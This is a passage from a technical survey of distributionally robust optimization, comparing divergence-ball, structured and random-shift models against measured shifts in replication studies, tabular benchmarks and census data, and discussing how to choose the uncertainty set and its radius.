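Zhu and colleagues tested this on a year of hourly precipitation maps from ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather. Each map is an 80 × 80 grid, so an unrestricted perturbation can change 6,400 values independently. They divided the grid into 16 blocks and trained a linear model to forecast each block's average precipitation six hours ahead, using only the current block averages. They computed worst cases for 730 later maps, with budgets that made the unrestricted worst-case risk twice the nominal risk. The moment budget favoured perturbations that are similar at nearby grid points.

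The table compares three ways of choosing four row patterns and four column patterns. Each leaves 16 free numbers per map. The excluded share is the part of the worst-case increase in risk that the restriction removes. The figures in brackets, calculated from the excluded shares, are the remaining worst-case risk as a multiple of the nominal risk.

| Patterns | Excluded share, moment budget | Excluded share, Wasserstein budget |
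|---|---|---|
| From the lossless conditions | 0% (2.00) | 0% (2.00) |
| Features the loss depends on | 75.6% (1.24) | 0% (2.00) |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 94.3% (1.06) | 24.4% (1.76) |

The loss features are enough under the Wasserstein budget, because removing the part of a perturbation outside them leaves the loss unchanged and never makes the perturbation larger. They are not enough under the moment budget, for the same reason as in the two-entry example. The PCA patterns do badly under both budgets, and worst under the moment budget. Zhu and colleagues also tried every combination of one to eight patterns of each kind, and confirmed that four of each is the smallest lossless choice. The excluded risk lay within their bounds for all 300 further sets of patterns they tested under each budget.

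The lossless restriction cut the computing time from 0.67 seconds to about a millisecond under the Wasserstein budget, and from 67 seconds to 0.13 seconds under the moment budget. It does not reduce conservatism, because a lossless restriction by definition leaves the worst-case risk unchanged. A restriction makes the worst case less pessimistic only if it excludes some risk, and whether that is an improvement depends on which shifts occur in practice. If precipitation shifts always followed the PCA patterns, a worst-case risk of 1.06 times the nominal risk would be valid under the moment budget, and the unrestricted figure of 2 times would be far too cautious. If the shifts can take other forms, 1.06 may be dangerously low. The experiment cannot show whether they do, because its perturbations come from the adversary and not from observed changes in the weather.

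## How conservative are divergence balls on shifts that have been measured?

To judge how conservative a ball is in practice, we need data from both the source and target distributions of a real shift, including outcomes. Psychologists have run the same experiments at many sites, so we can compare the worst case over the ball with the change that actually occurred. Researchers have also used machine-learning benchmarks to compare robust training with ERM on data from different states, schools and hospitals.

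### The same experiments at 65 sites

*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) analyses 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The data come from two replication projects in which laboratories followed a common protocol as closely as they could. The Pipeline project, on moral judgement, invited laboratories whose participants were expected to show the original effect, while Many Labs 1 accepted any laboratory that volunteered.

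For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every ordered pair of sites and treated one as the source and the other as the target. They used all the source data but only the target's covariates, such as age, gender, education, income and political views, to build a 95% prediction interval for the effect the target site would report. They checked whether the reported effect fell inside it.

To measure the shift, let T be 1 for participants who receive the treatment and 0 for the others, and let π be the probability of treatment. The quantity

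φ = TY/π − (1 − T)Y/(1 − π)

has the average treatment effect as its mean. Write φ_P(X) for its average at the source given the covariates. The difference between the effects at the two sites is then

E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] = ( E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)] ) + E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)].

The first term comes from differences in who took part, and reweighting the source participants removes it. The second comes from people with the same covariates responding differently at the two sites, which is a conditional shift. Jin and colleagues put both kinds of shift on a common scale. With L uncorrelated covariates, their measures are

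covariate shift = √( (1/L) Σ (E_Q[X_l] − E_P[X_l])² / Var_P(X_l) ),

conditional shift = E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)).

In these units, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift for most pairs of sites, and it tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger. This is consistent with earlier work, which found that covariates explain little of the difference between sites (less than 10% in a set of welfare-to-work experiments). Covariates can differ a lot between sites and still explain little if the treatment effect hardly depends on them. The pattern appears only after scaling, because the unscaled terms mix the size of the shift with how strongly the effect responds to it.

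### Coverage and width of four intervals

The researchers compared intervals built on four assumptions. Their own method centres the interval on the reweighted source estimate and assumes that the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift in either direction. The interval then extends on each side by

covariate shift × sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)).

If the covariates differ by 0.1 standard deviations and φ − φ_P(X) has a standard deviation of 2, this is 0.2. The calculation needs no outcomes from the target.

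The KL method finds the smallest and largest effects over a ball around the reweighted source distribution. (Jin and colleagues put the arguments of the divergence in the opposite order from the convention here.) A joint ball around the original source would need a larger radius because, by the chain rule, it would also have to cover the covariate shift. Jin and colleagues set the radius of their ball at the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences over all pairs of sites. This requires the target outcomes that the method is supposed to predict, so nobody could do it in a real application.

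| Assumption | Coverage of the 95% intervals | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Too low | Too narrow |
| Covariate shift only | Too low, sometimes lower than with no shift | Too narrow |
| KL worst case | Reaches 95% | Much wider than the intervals in the next row |
| Conditional shift at most as large as covariate shift | Reaches 95% for most hypotheses | Much narrower than the KL intervals |

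Assuming covariate shift can do worse than assuming no shift because it underestimates the uncertainty that remains after reweighting. Reweighting also did not reliably bring the source estimate closer to the target estimate.

The KL intervals are wide for two reasons. First, the same radius is used for every pair of sites, so pairs that hardly differ get the margin needed for the most different ones. Second, the adversary uses the whole divergence to change the treatment effect, while a real difference between laboratories also changes many things unrelated to it. The comparison doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

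In a second test, Jin and colleagues calibrated both methods on other hypotheses studied at the same sites, which is feasible in practice. Their own intervals covered close to 95% of the target estimates and were nearly as short as those of an ideal version that is given the true ratio of conditional to covariate shift. The KL intervals were still much wider, so the earlier, unrealistic choice of radius does not explain their width.

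### Many small changes that partly cancel

In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025) propose a model of shift that would explain these results. They call a shift sparse if it affects only part of the distribution, as covariate shift does, and dense if many small changes affect every part of it. Dense shift can arise, for example, when laboratories try to follow the same protocol but deviate from it in many minor ways.

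To construct such a shift, divide the possible data points into m pieces that are equally likely under P. Give each piece an independent positive random weight W_j, and multiply its probability by r_j = W_j divided by the average weight. Let τ be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For large m, the chi-square divergence is then about τ². If ℓ_j is the mean loss in piece j and m_ℓ is the overall mean loss, the expected loss changes by

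E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = (1/m) Σ (r_j − 1)(ℓ_j − m_ℓ).

The terms have random signs, so they partly cancel. If the pieces are small enough for the loss to vary little within each one, the change has a standard deviation of about

τσ/√m,

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. A chi-square ball just large enough to cover Q has radius τ² and allows the expected loss to rise by up to τσ, so the worst case is √m times the typical change. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove a central limit theorem for this model: the change in the mean of any function with finite variance is approximately normal, with the standard deviation above.

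The earlier example with five data points showed this effect on a small scale. The root-mean-square change in the loss over the 120 possible orders of the weights is 0.2, while the worst order changes the loss by 0.4. With n points, the worst-order change is √(n − 1) times the root-mean-square change.

Suppose each piece becomes either half as likely or one and a half times as likely, with equal chance. The chi-square divergence is then about 0.25, and the ball allows a rise of half a standard deviation. With 100 pieces the typical change is 0.05 standard deviations, and with 10,000 it is 0.005. The divergence is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how much cancellation to expect.

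This holds for a loss fixed independently of the shift. A loss chosen with knowledge of the weights could rise by the full half standard deviation.

### Worst-case and average intervals

*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) compares ordinary and distributionally robust intervals for an estimated mean. With n observations from a normal distribution with variance 1, the ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of the estimate. Covering every mean in a KL ball of radius ρ adds √(2ρ) to each side, however large the sample.

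For 1,000 observations, the ordinary interval is ±0.062. The shift with 100 pieces has a KL divergence of about 0.13, so the worst-case interval is ±0.57. If the shift is random, its variance adds to the sampling variance, for a total of 1/1,000 + 0.25/100 = 0.0035. The resulting interval is ±0.12, about a fifth as wide as the worst-case interval.

The random model can be used without knowing m or τ separately. If the target means of several covariates are known, one can compute the usual t-statistic for the difference between each covariate's sample mean and its target mean. Without a shift, the squared t-statistics average about 1. In this example they average about 3.5, so the ordinary interval should be widened by a factor of √3.5, again giving ±0.12. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann also estimate this factor by comparing several estimators of the same quantity that should agree when there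 is no shift.

A random dense shift therefore acts like extra sampling error, except that collecting more source data doesn't reduce it. In the example, even an unlimited source sample estimates the target mean no better than 400 observations from the target would. A chi-square ball needs a radius of 0.01 to allow for two standard deviations of this error, but 0.25 to contain the target distribution.

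### Why dense shifts also challenge structured sets

The remedies in the previous sections hold most of the distribution fixed, but a dense shift leaves nothing exactly fixed. In Jeong and Rothenhäusler's model, the mean outcome within a group that makes up a share a of the population changes by a random amount with standard deviation

(τ/√m) · σ_A/√a,

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the outcome within the group. In the example with 100 pieces, this is 0.16 within-group standard deviations for a tenth of the population. Group DRO assumes that the change is zero, as does covariate shift if the groups consist of people with the same inputs. The target therefore lies outside both uncertainty sets, whatever their radius. The undercoverage of the covariate-only intervals in the replication projects is what one would expect in that case.

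Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the model on gene activity in 44 human tissues, treating each tissue as a separate dataset. They drew 1,000 random pairs of genes and measured how strongly each pair varied together in each tissue. With the brain cortex as the target, the differences between it and the other tissues followed the normal distribution that the model predicts. A shift confined to a few genes would have left most pairs unchanged and changed a few a lot.

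The model also implies that related datasets deviate from the target in similar ways, which suggests giving each source dataset a single weight instead of weighting individual data points. Jeong and Rothenhäusler choose the weights so that the mixture of sources matches the target on the averages of many functions of the inputs. When the target was the brain cortex, the frontal cortex received a weight of 0.78, the cerebellum 0.17, and two fat tissues together about 0.05.

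They used the same method to predict income in other US states from Californian data, to which they gradually added data from Puerto Rico. They chose the weights by matching the shares of about 500 occupations. For Washington, the added data steadily increased the error under both equal weighting and the usual covariate-shift weighting. The new method avoided most of this increase by giving Puerto Rico a weight close to zero. For Texas, a little Puerto Rican data reduced the error of every method, but only the new one kept its error low once Puerto Rican data dominated the training set. The method resembles Group DRO in using a mixture of sources, but unlabelled target data, rather than an adversary, determine the mixture.

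### Where the random model stops applying

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these replication projects, where experimenters try to keep everything the same and differences arise by accident. Someone chooses the direction of the shift when one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people, or when a hospital changes its testing policy. If recruiters match the observed covariates exactly, the measured covariate shift is zero even if the unobserved variables differ, and Jin and colleagues accept that a worst-case analysis may then be necessary.

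They also tested four hypotheses on 13 survey panels that other researchers had chosen for their diversity. The covariate shift again exceeded the conditional shift for most pairs, by a wider margin than before. The resulting intervals had valid coverage and were shorter than the KL intervals, but much longer than necessary. A likely reason is that researchers who want diverse panels choose them by observable variables, which increases the covariate shift more than the conditional shift. Calibrating the ratio between the two shifts on some of the panels made the intervals for the others much shorter.

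The random model partly explains why the covariate shift bounds the conditional shift. Some of the variation in φ comes from random treatment assignment, and that part can't shift because the experimenters fix the treatment probability. The conditional shift is therefore approximately normal, with a standard deviation no larger than that of a standardised difference in a covariate.

This alone doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. With many covariates, the covariate measure gets close to that standard deviation, and a normal variable stays within one standard deviation of its mean only 68% of the time. So the 95% coverage is an empirical finding about these projects, where the conditional shifts were mostly well below the bound. To match a chosen confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest multiplying the normal quantile by a constant such as 0.75. For 95%, the quantile is 1.96, so this allows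 a conditional shift of up to 1.47 times the covariate shift.

### Robust training on natural shifts

The replication study evaluates intervals for treatment effects, so it doesn't show whether training against a ball produces better predictors. Benchmarks of tabular data test this. They are demanding because tables often omit important variables and the relation between the inputs and the label changes from place to place.

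*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. The methods included chi-square and CVaR balls and Group DRO, all applied to a standard neural network. Training used no information about the target. No method consistently beat the ordinary baselines, which were a standard neural network and three kinds of boosted decision trees. The robust methods reduced the gap between source and target accuracy but lowered source accuracy.

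A robust model can halve the gap between source and target accuracy and still be worse on both. For example, a standard model's accuracy might fall from 90% on the source to 80% on the target, while the robust model's falls from 84% to 79%.

Across all tasks and methods, target accuracy correlated with source accuracy at 0.81. Some of that correlation must reflect differences in difficulty between tasks, but it still suggests that choosing a model by its ordinary error is often reasonable under natural shifts. Hu and colleagues showed that minimising the worst-case 0–1 loss over the ball amounts to the same choice, although training against the ball can raise ordinary error.

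Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, ran a much larger comparison on US census data. They trained models in one state and tested them in another, predicting income, whether someone had moved house, and public health insurance. The three tasks gave 7,650 pairs of source and target in total. The 22 algorithms included KL, chi-square, CVaR and Wasserstein DRO, and a method that combines several kinds of uncertainty set. They found that most of the harm came from changes in the distribution of Y given X. They also cite *WhyShift*, an earlier benchmark of 169 pairs by Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, as evidence that DRO is ineffective on real tabular shifts.

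Their own method writes each record out in words, uses a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and then trains a small neural network on those numbers. They counted only the pairs on which the best method led the second-best by more than one percentage point. Without further training on the target, their method was best in 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for health insurance. The methods that used the ordinary table columns, including the five DRO methods and the decision trees, were together best in the rest.

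Tuning is unlikely to explain poor performance by DRO, because the researchers chose every method's settings using 32 labelled examples from the target state, which are often unavailable in practice. They call this selection near-oracle, but it is also noisy, since a measured accuracy of 80% on 32 examples has a standard error of about 7 points. Comparing a robust neural network with ordinary boosted trees mixes the effect of the training objective with that of the model, so the fairest test of DRO is against the same network trained with ERM.

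Training on a few target labels helped more reliably than any general form of caution. On the 500 health-insurance pairs with the strongest conditional shifts, training the new method further on another 32 target examples raised its macro F1, which weights both classes equally, by 5.4 points. The average gain over all 2,550 pairs was 1.2 points. For moving house and health insurance, splitting 64 target labels between tuning and training also worked better than using all of them for tuning.

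### Too large a ball or the wrong one

A robust method can fail because its ball contains the target along with much worse distributions, or because the target lies outside the ball. Accuracy on the target doesn't distinguish these failures. Both occurred in the replication study. The KL intervals were valid but too wide, and the covariate-only intervals were based on a set that excluded the real shift.

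The table shows the accuracy losses that Gardner and colleagues report for tuned decision trees on four of the 15 tasks, including those with the largest, median and smallest losses. The last column is the smallest chi-square radius that gives a valid bound on the target error, assuming a source error of 20%.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost | Smallest valid radius |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct, different schools | 34.5 points | 0.74 |
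| Loan repayment, different level of estimated risk | 22.6 points | 0.32 |
| High blood lead in children, different poverty level | 5.1 points | 0.016 |
| Income, different region | 1.25 points | 0.001 |

With a radius of 1, the worst-case error is 60% for every task. That is close to the 54% implied for the task with different schools but far above the 25% for the median task. The valid radii differ by a factor of about 760, so no single radius suits all the shifts. The benchmark includes only tasks where the baselines' source and target accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount, so milder shifts are underrepresented.

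These radii give valid bounds for one model's error, but the balls may not contain the target distribution. In another task, the model diagnoses hypertension in people from a different body mass index category. If body mass index is one of the inputs, no value in the target occurs in training, so no KL or chi-square ball contains the target. The bound from a ball of radius 1 could then greatly overstate the error even though the ball excludes the target.

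In the census data, by contrast, people in different states mostly have the same range of ages, jobs and incomes, so a joint ball can in principle contain the shift between states, even when the distribution of Y given X changes. But the adversary changes that distribution by making the model's current mistakes more common, whereas the real change depends on local conditions that aren't in the data. Even 32 labelled examples from the target state give some information about those conditions, which a larger radius can't provide.

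## How should the shift class and the radius be chosen, and what if the class is wrong?

The best evidence about which shifts to guard against usually comes from a past shift that degraded a model's performance. It can suggest what is likely to change and by how much, but it can also mislead, so it matters what happens when the chosen class is wrong.

### Learning the class from a past shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance into parts that call for different remedies. Write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's expected loss at input x in training and in use. R_P has no value at inputs that never occur in training, and R_Q has none at inputs that never occur in use. The researchers therefore compare the two on a shared distribution S, which puts most of its weight on inputs common to both:

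s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs under P and Q. The total rise in loss is the sum of three differences:

harder mix: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P],

changed labels: E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P],

new inputs: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q].

Suppose 80% of people are young in training and 20% in use. The model errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old in training. In use, these rates rise to 10% and 25%, so the overall error rises from 8% to 22%. If the shared distribution weights the two age groups equally, the harder mix accounts for 4.5 points of the rise, changed labels for 5 and new inputs for 4.5.

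A classifier trained to tell training inputs from target inputs supplies the weights, so the densities don't have to be estimated. If there are equal numbers of training and target points, each training point's weight is proportional to its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target point's weight is proportional to its estimated probability of coming from the training data. The method needs enough labelled target data to measure the loss, but doesn't need as much as training a new model would.

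Cai and colleagues tested the diagnostic method on census data, where the task was to predict whether people have a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis.

| Shift | Main source of the drop | Remedy | Target accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education missing from the inputs | Changed labels | Add education | 61% to 70% |
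| Only people up to 25 in the training data | New inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 in the training data | Change in inputs, with a larger share from the harder mix | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

The same diagnosis helps in choosing an uncertainty set. If a harder mix of inputs causes most of the drop, a set that allows only covariate shift is suitable. If changed labels cause most of it, that set excludes the target distribution, and the modeller must let a conditional distribution vary or find the missing variable. If the target includes inputs that never occur in training, no KL or chi-square ball around the training distribution contains it.

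Any summary Z of the data can replace X in the calculation. If Z is the group label, the middle difference measures how much of the drop came from changes within groups, which tests the assumption behind Group DRO.

A remedy for one kind of shift can also make another worse. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) learns features with similar distributions in the training and target data. On satellite images of land use, it reduced the loss due to a change in the features. But the relation between features and labels then differed more between the two datasets, and DANN did no better than ERM on the target.

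Past drops in performance reveal little about a kind of change that has not happened before. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online retailer that predicted which customers would stop buying. The retailer trained its model on customers who joined before October 2012. Until then, no offer had exceeded a 20% discount, but that month it launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion. For customers who joined a year or more later, the AUROC was 0.676 instead of 0.729 for a neural network, and 0.686 instead of 0.736 for boosted trees. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random customer who leaves above a random one who stays.

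The promotion attracted different customers and also changed the relationship between their behaviour and whether they left. Emails with large discounts had been a sign that a customer would leave, but came to indicate that the customer would stay. Duan and colleagues show that both changes occurred but not how much each contributed to the drop. They advise researchers to list the likely shifts at the start, simulate them, and report both average and worst-case results.

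### Using partial facts about the target

Sometimes a modeller has no data from the target but knows a few facts about it, such as the average age of the population. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, use such facts to move the centre of the ball. Let ψ(z) be a list of features whose averages under the target are known, at least to within a range. Among all distributions that agree with these facts, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from P. If the averages are known exactly, its density ratio is

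r = exp(λᵀψ(z)) / E_P[exp(λᵀψ(z))],

with λ set so that the averages come out right. This has the same form as the worst case over a KL ball, but the weights depend on the known features instead of the loss.

They then put a small KL ball around the resulting distribution and keep only the distributions in it that agree with the known facts. (Their divergence takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one used here.) The ball guards only against sampling error. With radius ρ and n training points, the probability that the chosen model's true loss exceeds its worst-case loss shrinks roughly like exp(−ρn). For large samples, no other method based on the same projected data gives a tighter upper bound on the true loss with the same reliability.

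The gain can be large in high dimensions. In the example with 1,000 normal coordinates, suppose the modeller knows only that the sum of the coordinates rises by 100 on average. The method then raises every mean by 0.1, which is the true shift. This moves the centre by 5 nats, but the radius can stay small.

However, the guarantee assumes that the target is the closest distribution that fits the facts. If 500 of the means rise by 0.2 and the others stay the same, the sum also rises by 100. The method still predicts a rise of 0.1 in each coordinate, which is wrong for all of them. Sutter and colleagues prove that any target with a density ratio is the closest distribution for some choice of ψ, but the ψ in their proof is the logarithm of the unknown density ratio.

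The method was tested on heart-disease diagnosis with 20 training patients, among whom men over 60 were heavily over-represented. With a carefully chosen radius, it classified about as well as logistic regression trained on all 303 patients. The known facts were the averages of every variable, including the diagnosis, over all 303 patients to within 0.001, a precision available in few applications.

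### Setting the radius

When only a few things can change, we can measure past shifts on the same scale as the radius. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients were over 65 in the training data, and the share in the next four years was 25%, 34%, 38% and 41%. The largest KL divergence from the training share is 0.027, for the year with 41%. If next year's divergence and the four past ones are equally likely to be the largest, next year's will exceed 0.027 with probability one in five. Reducing that probability to 5% requires 19 past shifts, with the radius set to the largest of their divergences.

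Without such a record, the modeller can start from the largest plausible change in a quantity people understand, then check how much performance is lost by protecting against it. In the earlier example, a model predicts one number for everyone, when 90% of people have the value 0 and 10% have the value 1. A chi-square ball of radius ρ lets the minority's share grow to 0.1 + 0.3√ρ. Under squared loss, the robust prediction equals that share until the share reaches 0.5.

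| Radius | Largest minority share | Average loss | Standard deviation of the loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 0.11 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.44 | 30% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 1.78 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each step lowers the standard deviation by 0.06. Going from a 10% to a 20% share adds only 0.01 to the average loss, while going from 40% to 50% adds 0.07.

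Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, recommend choosing the radius from a curve of this kind, which plots average cost against worst-case sensitivity. They object to the common practice of setting the radius by a confidence level such as 95%, because that level is chosen without regard to the data or the cost function. Cross-validation uses both, but it measures only average cost and is likely to choose too small a radius.

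The curve can also guide the choice of set, because each set has its own measure of sensitivity. For a smooth f-divergence, the measure is the standard deviation of the cost, and for total variation it is the gap between the highest and lowest possible cost. A Wasserstein ball controls sensitivity to small changes in the outcomes. Gotoh and colleagues suggest checking which sensitivity is high for the ordinary solution and using the set that reduces it. The choice matters because one set may lead to ordering more stock and another to ordering less. The curve shows the trade-off between expected cost and robustness, but not how large a shift to expect.

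Among the f-divergences, Hu and colleagues recommend KL when the shift may concentrate on a few small groups, because chi-square penalises large weights more steeply. For example, to allow a group to grow from 1% to 10% of the population, the ball needs a KL radius of 0.14 or a chi-square radius of 0.82. If the population instead consists of two equal groups, the same KL ball allows one of them to grow to 76%, while the chi-square ball allows 95%. KL therefore covers the growth of the rare group while allowing less unwanted shift elsewhere.

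For the joint ball, where ρ is hard to interpret, Duchi and Namkoong offer two rules of thumb for choosing f and ρ. The first is to sort the training data by the value of Y, cut it into five equal groups, and hold out a fifth of each. The user trains models with different f and ρ on the rest and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its worst held-out group. The second is to tune f and ρ on a small dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. In simulations, both rules gave good results on the worst subpopulation, with a moderate rise in average loss. The second worked even when the rare group differed a lot from the one used for tuning. Neither rule gives any guarantee about shifts outside the chosen ball.

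### Fixing an acceptable loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing does away with the radius. The user names an acceptable loss τ, and the method looks for the model with the smallest k such that

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + k · W₁(Q, P) for every distribution Q,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance with p = 1. DRO gives one bound for every distribution within the radius and none beyond it. Satisficing gives a bound at every distance, but the bound gets looser as the distance grows.

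*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* compared the two methods in August 2026, using Wasserstein balls for DRO. In one example, the loss is |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1 and every training value of z is 1. ERM chooses x = 1, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. Satisficing with an acceptable loss of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4. If z turns out to be 2, satisficing has a loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for ERM and DRO. If z stays at 1, its loss is 0.6 and theirs is 0.

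When the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO does better than satisficing. The size gives a radius for which the ball contains the target. When the researchers set satisficing's τ to ERM's worst-case loss over the same ball, the two methods have about equal penalties for caution, but satisficing still has a term that grows with the shift. In a simulated ordering problem with two products and 500 random shift directions, DRO had a lower loss overall than satisficing, which did worse than ERM.

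Satisficing can be the better choice when the user knows the direction of the shift but badly underestimates its size. It is guaranteed to be less sensitive to the shift if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true distance, where L bounds how fast the loss can change with z. For example, if k is half of L, a guess of at most half the true distance is enough. When the guess is correct or too large, the theory does not determine which method is better.

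A simulation of ten shops facing higher demand gave similar results. Satisficing cost less than DRO when the guess was far too small. When the guess was too large, the result depended on the price of ordering in advance. When that price was 5 per unit, compared with 30 for an emergency order, DRO overstocked and cost much more than satisficing or ERM. When it was 20 per unit, DRO could be cheaper than satisficing.

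The theory compares upper bounds on the loss, not the losses themselves. When the shift direction is known, the comparison also uses it to set τ for satisficing but gives DRO only a distance, so DRO's ball still extends in every direction. It would be fairer to give DRO a structured set containing only shifts in the known direction, but the simulations do not include this case.

### When the class is wrong

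The earlier classifier errs on 8% of one group and 12% of another, and the groups had equal shares in training. If the second group's share can grow to at most 80% and nothing else changes, the error is at most 11.2%.

Suppose the shares stay equal but the makeup of the second group changes. In training, 10% of its members wear glasses, and the classifier errs on 48% of them and on 8% of the rest, which gives the group's 12% error. In use, 40% wear glasses, so the group's error is 0.4 × 48% + 0.6 × 8% = 24%. The first group's error is 8%, so the overall error is the average of the two, 16%.

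| Uncertainty set | Worst-case error | Contains the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Second group's share at most 80% | 11.2% | No |
| Any mix of the two groups | 12% | No |
| Joint KL ball, radius 0.19 | 33% | Yes |

The true error of 16% is well above both group bounds and less than half the joint ball's bound. Enlarging the group set cannot help, because no mix of the original groups can produce an error above 12%. If the distribution inside the second group can change without limit, the overall error could be anything from 4% to 54%.

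The joint ball contains this target because the target's KL divergence is only 0.16. This is partly luck, since the radius came from a change in group shares and is unrelated to how many people wear glasses.

The decomposition of Cai and colleagues would reveal the mistake afterwards. With the group label as Z, it attributes the whole rise from 10% to 16% to changes inside the groups. Before deployment, the modeller can look for such weaknesses by measuring the error in subgroups of each group, but must know which subgroups to check.

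Group DRO failed in this way when Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group in CelebA from people without glasses to people with glasses. Progressive data expansion, which starts training on a small, balanced set of groups and adds the remaining data in stages, had the best worst-group accuracy on the original data, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 56.3% after the change, below Group DRO's 59.8%. A method's ranking on benchmarks where the groups stay the same may therefore be a poor guide to its performance when they change.

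### A small ball around each structured shift

One compromise is to allow large changes of the expected kind and small changes of any other kind. In the example, the second group's share can rise to 80%, and each group's distribution can also move within a KL ball of radius 0.02. The worst-case error is then 18%, which is a valid bound on the true error of 16% and far below the joint ball's 33%.

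The set still does not contain the target. Containing it would take an inner radius of 0.31, and the worst-case error would then be 42%. This is higher than for the joint ball because the adversary could make a large change inside both groups and also change their shares. The compromise therefore works best when the unexpected changes are small.

Jo and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball inside each group, with a radius proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. This suits sampling error, which is larger in small groups. But a real shift in the distribution can affect a large group just as much as a small one, and their rule leaves the large group almost unprotected.

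Darzi and Marx (2025), in *Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts*, build a combined set from transformations that leave the label unchanged, such as rotating an image. Their method, STAR, places an f-divergence ball around each transformed version of the training sample. The adversary first picks a transformation T and then reweights the transformed data within the radius. If P_T is the distribution of the transformed data, the uncertainty set contains every Q with

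D_f(Q‖P_T) ≤ ρ for at least one permitted T.

One can compute the worst case for a given model by applying each transformation, putting the resulting losses into the dual formula for the ball, and taking the largest value. With no transformations, STAR is the same as ordinary DRO.

Transformations let the set include inputs that reweighting cannot reach. For instance, rotated digits may be at an infinite divergence from upright ones, but a single transformation produces them. The 1,000-coordinate shift is also a transformation, which adds 0.1 to every coordinate. Suppose the adversary may add the same amount, up to 0.1, to every coordinate and then reweight within a KL budget of 0.005. The expected value of ℓ = x₁ can rise by 0.1 through the transformation and by another 0.1 through reweighting. The total of 0.2 is twice the true rise, whereas the joint ball needed to cover the shift allows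 a rise of 3.16.

Darzi and Marx prove that a model trained on a large enough sample has a worst-case error over the permitted shifts that is close to the lowest achievable. They also show how much extra data is needed because the adversary can choose among those shifts. STAR outperformed their baselines on synthetic data and image benchmarks.

For the 0–1 loss, however, Hu and colleagues' theorem implies that the inner ball does not change which classifier ranks first, at least until the worst-case error reaches 100%. Around each transformed sample, worst-case error rises with ordinary error, so it is highest for the transformation on which the classifier makes the most mistakes. Ranking classifiers by STAR's worst case is therefore the same as ranking them by each one's error on its hardest transformation. The ball makes the reported bound more cautious, and in practice it can still affect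 training, because training uses a smooth loss.

### The case for the plain ball

The joint ball remains usable when nobody can name the groups, mechanisms or transformations that may change. Privacy rules may prevent an organisation from recording group membership, and the people a model serves badly may not belong to any group that its designers thought of. *DRO–REBEL (2025)* studies the training of language models on human preferences, where the future mix of preferences is unknown. With KL, chi-square and Wasserstein balls, its methods outperformed the baselines and earlier DRO variants on mixes that did not occur in training.

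Duchi and Namkoong show the benefit in a simulated regression in which one input affects the outcome differently in the 5% of cases where its value is highest. Training used no prior information about this difference. Larger radii lowered the 90th percentile of the loss and raised the average loss only slightly.

In another of their simulations, the rule that determines the label gradually rotates away from the one in the training data, which is a conditional shift. ERM had the lowest average loss without a shift, and the most robust model had the lowest under large shifts. They measured the hinge loss, which penalises mistakes more when the model is more confident, so the robust model may have had a lower loss because it was less confident, without being right more often.

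How much this protection worsens typical performance depends on the tail of the loss. Duchi and Namkoong argue that the effect is small when the tail is light, meaning that very large losses are rare. In some cases there is no effect. If a linear regression model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise the probability of an error above any given threshold. They therefore minimise both the average loss and the worst-case risk for every f and ρ. The same is true of ordinary least squares when the inputs and the label are jointly normal.

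With unlimited data, robust training then gives the same model as ERM, but with a finite sample its estimates may be noisier than ERM's. Light tails are also a strong assumption for real data, since they rule out the outliers that Zhai and colleagues blame for much of DRO's poor performance.

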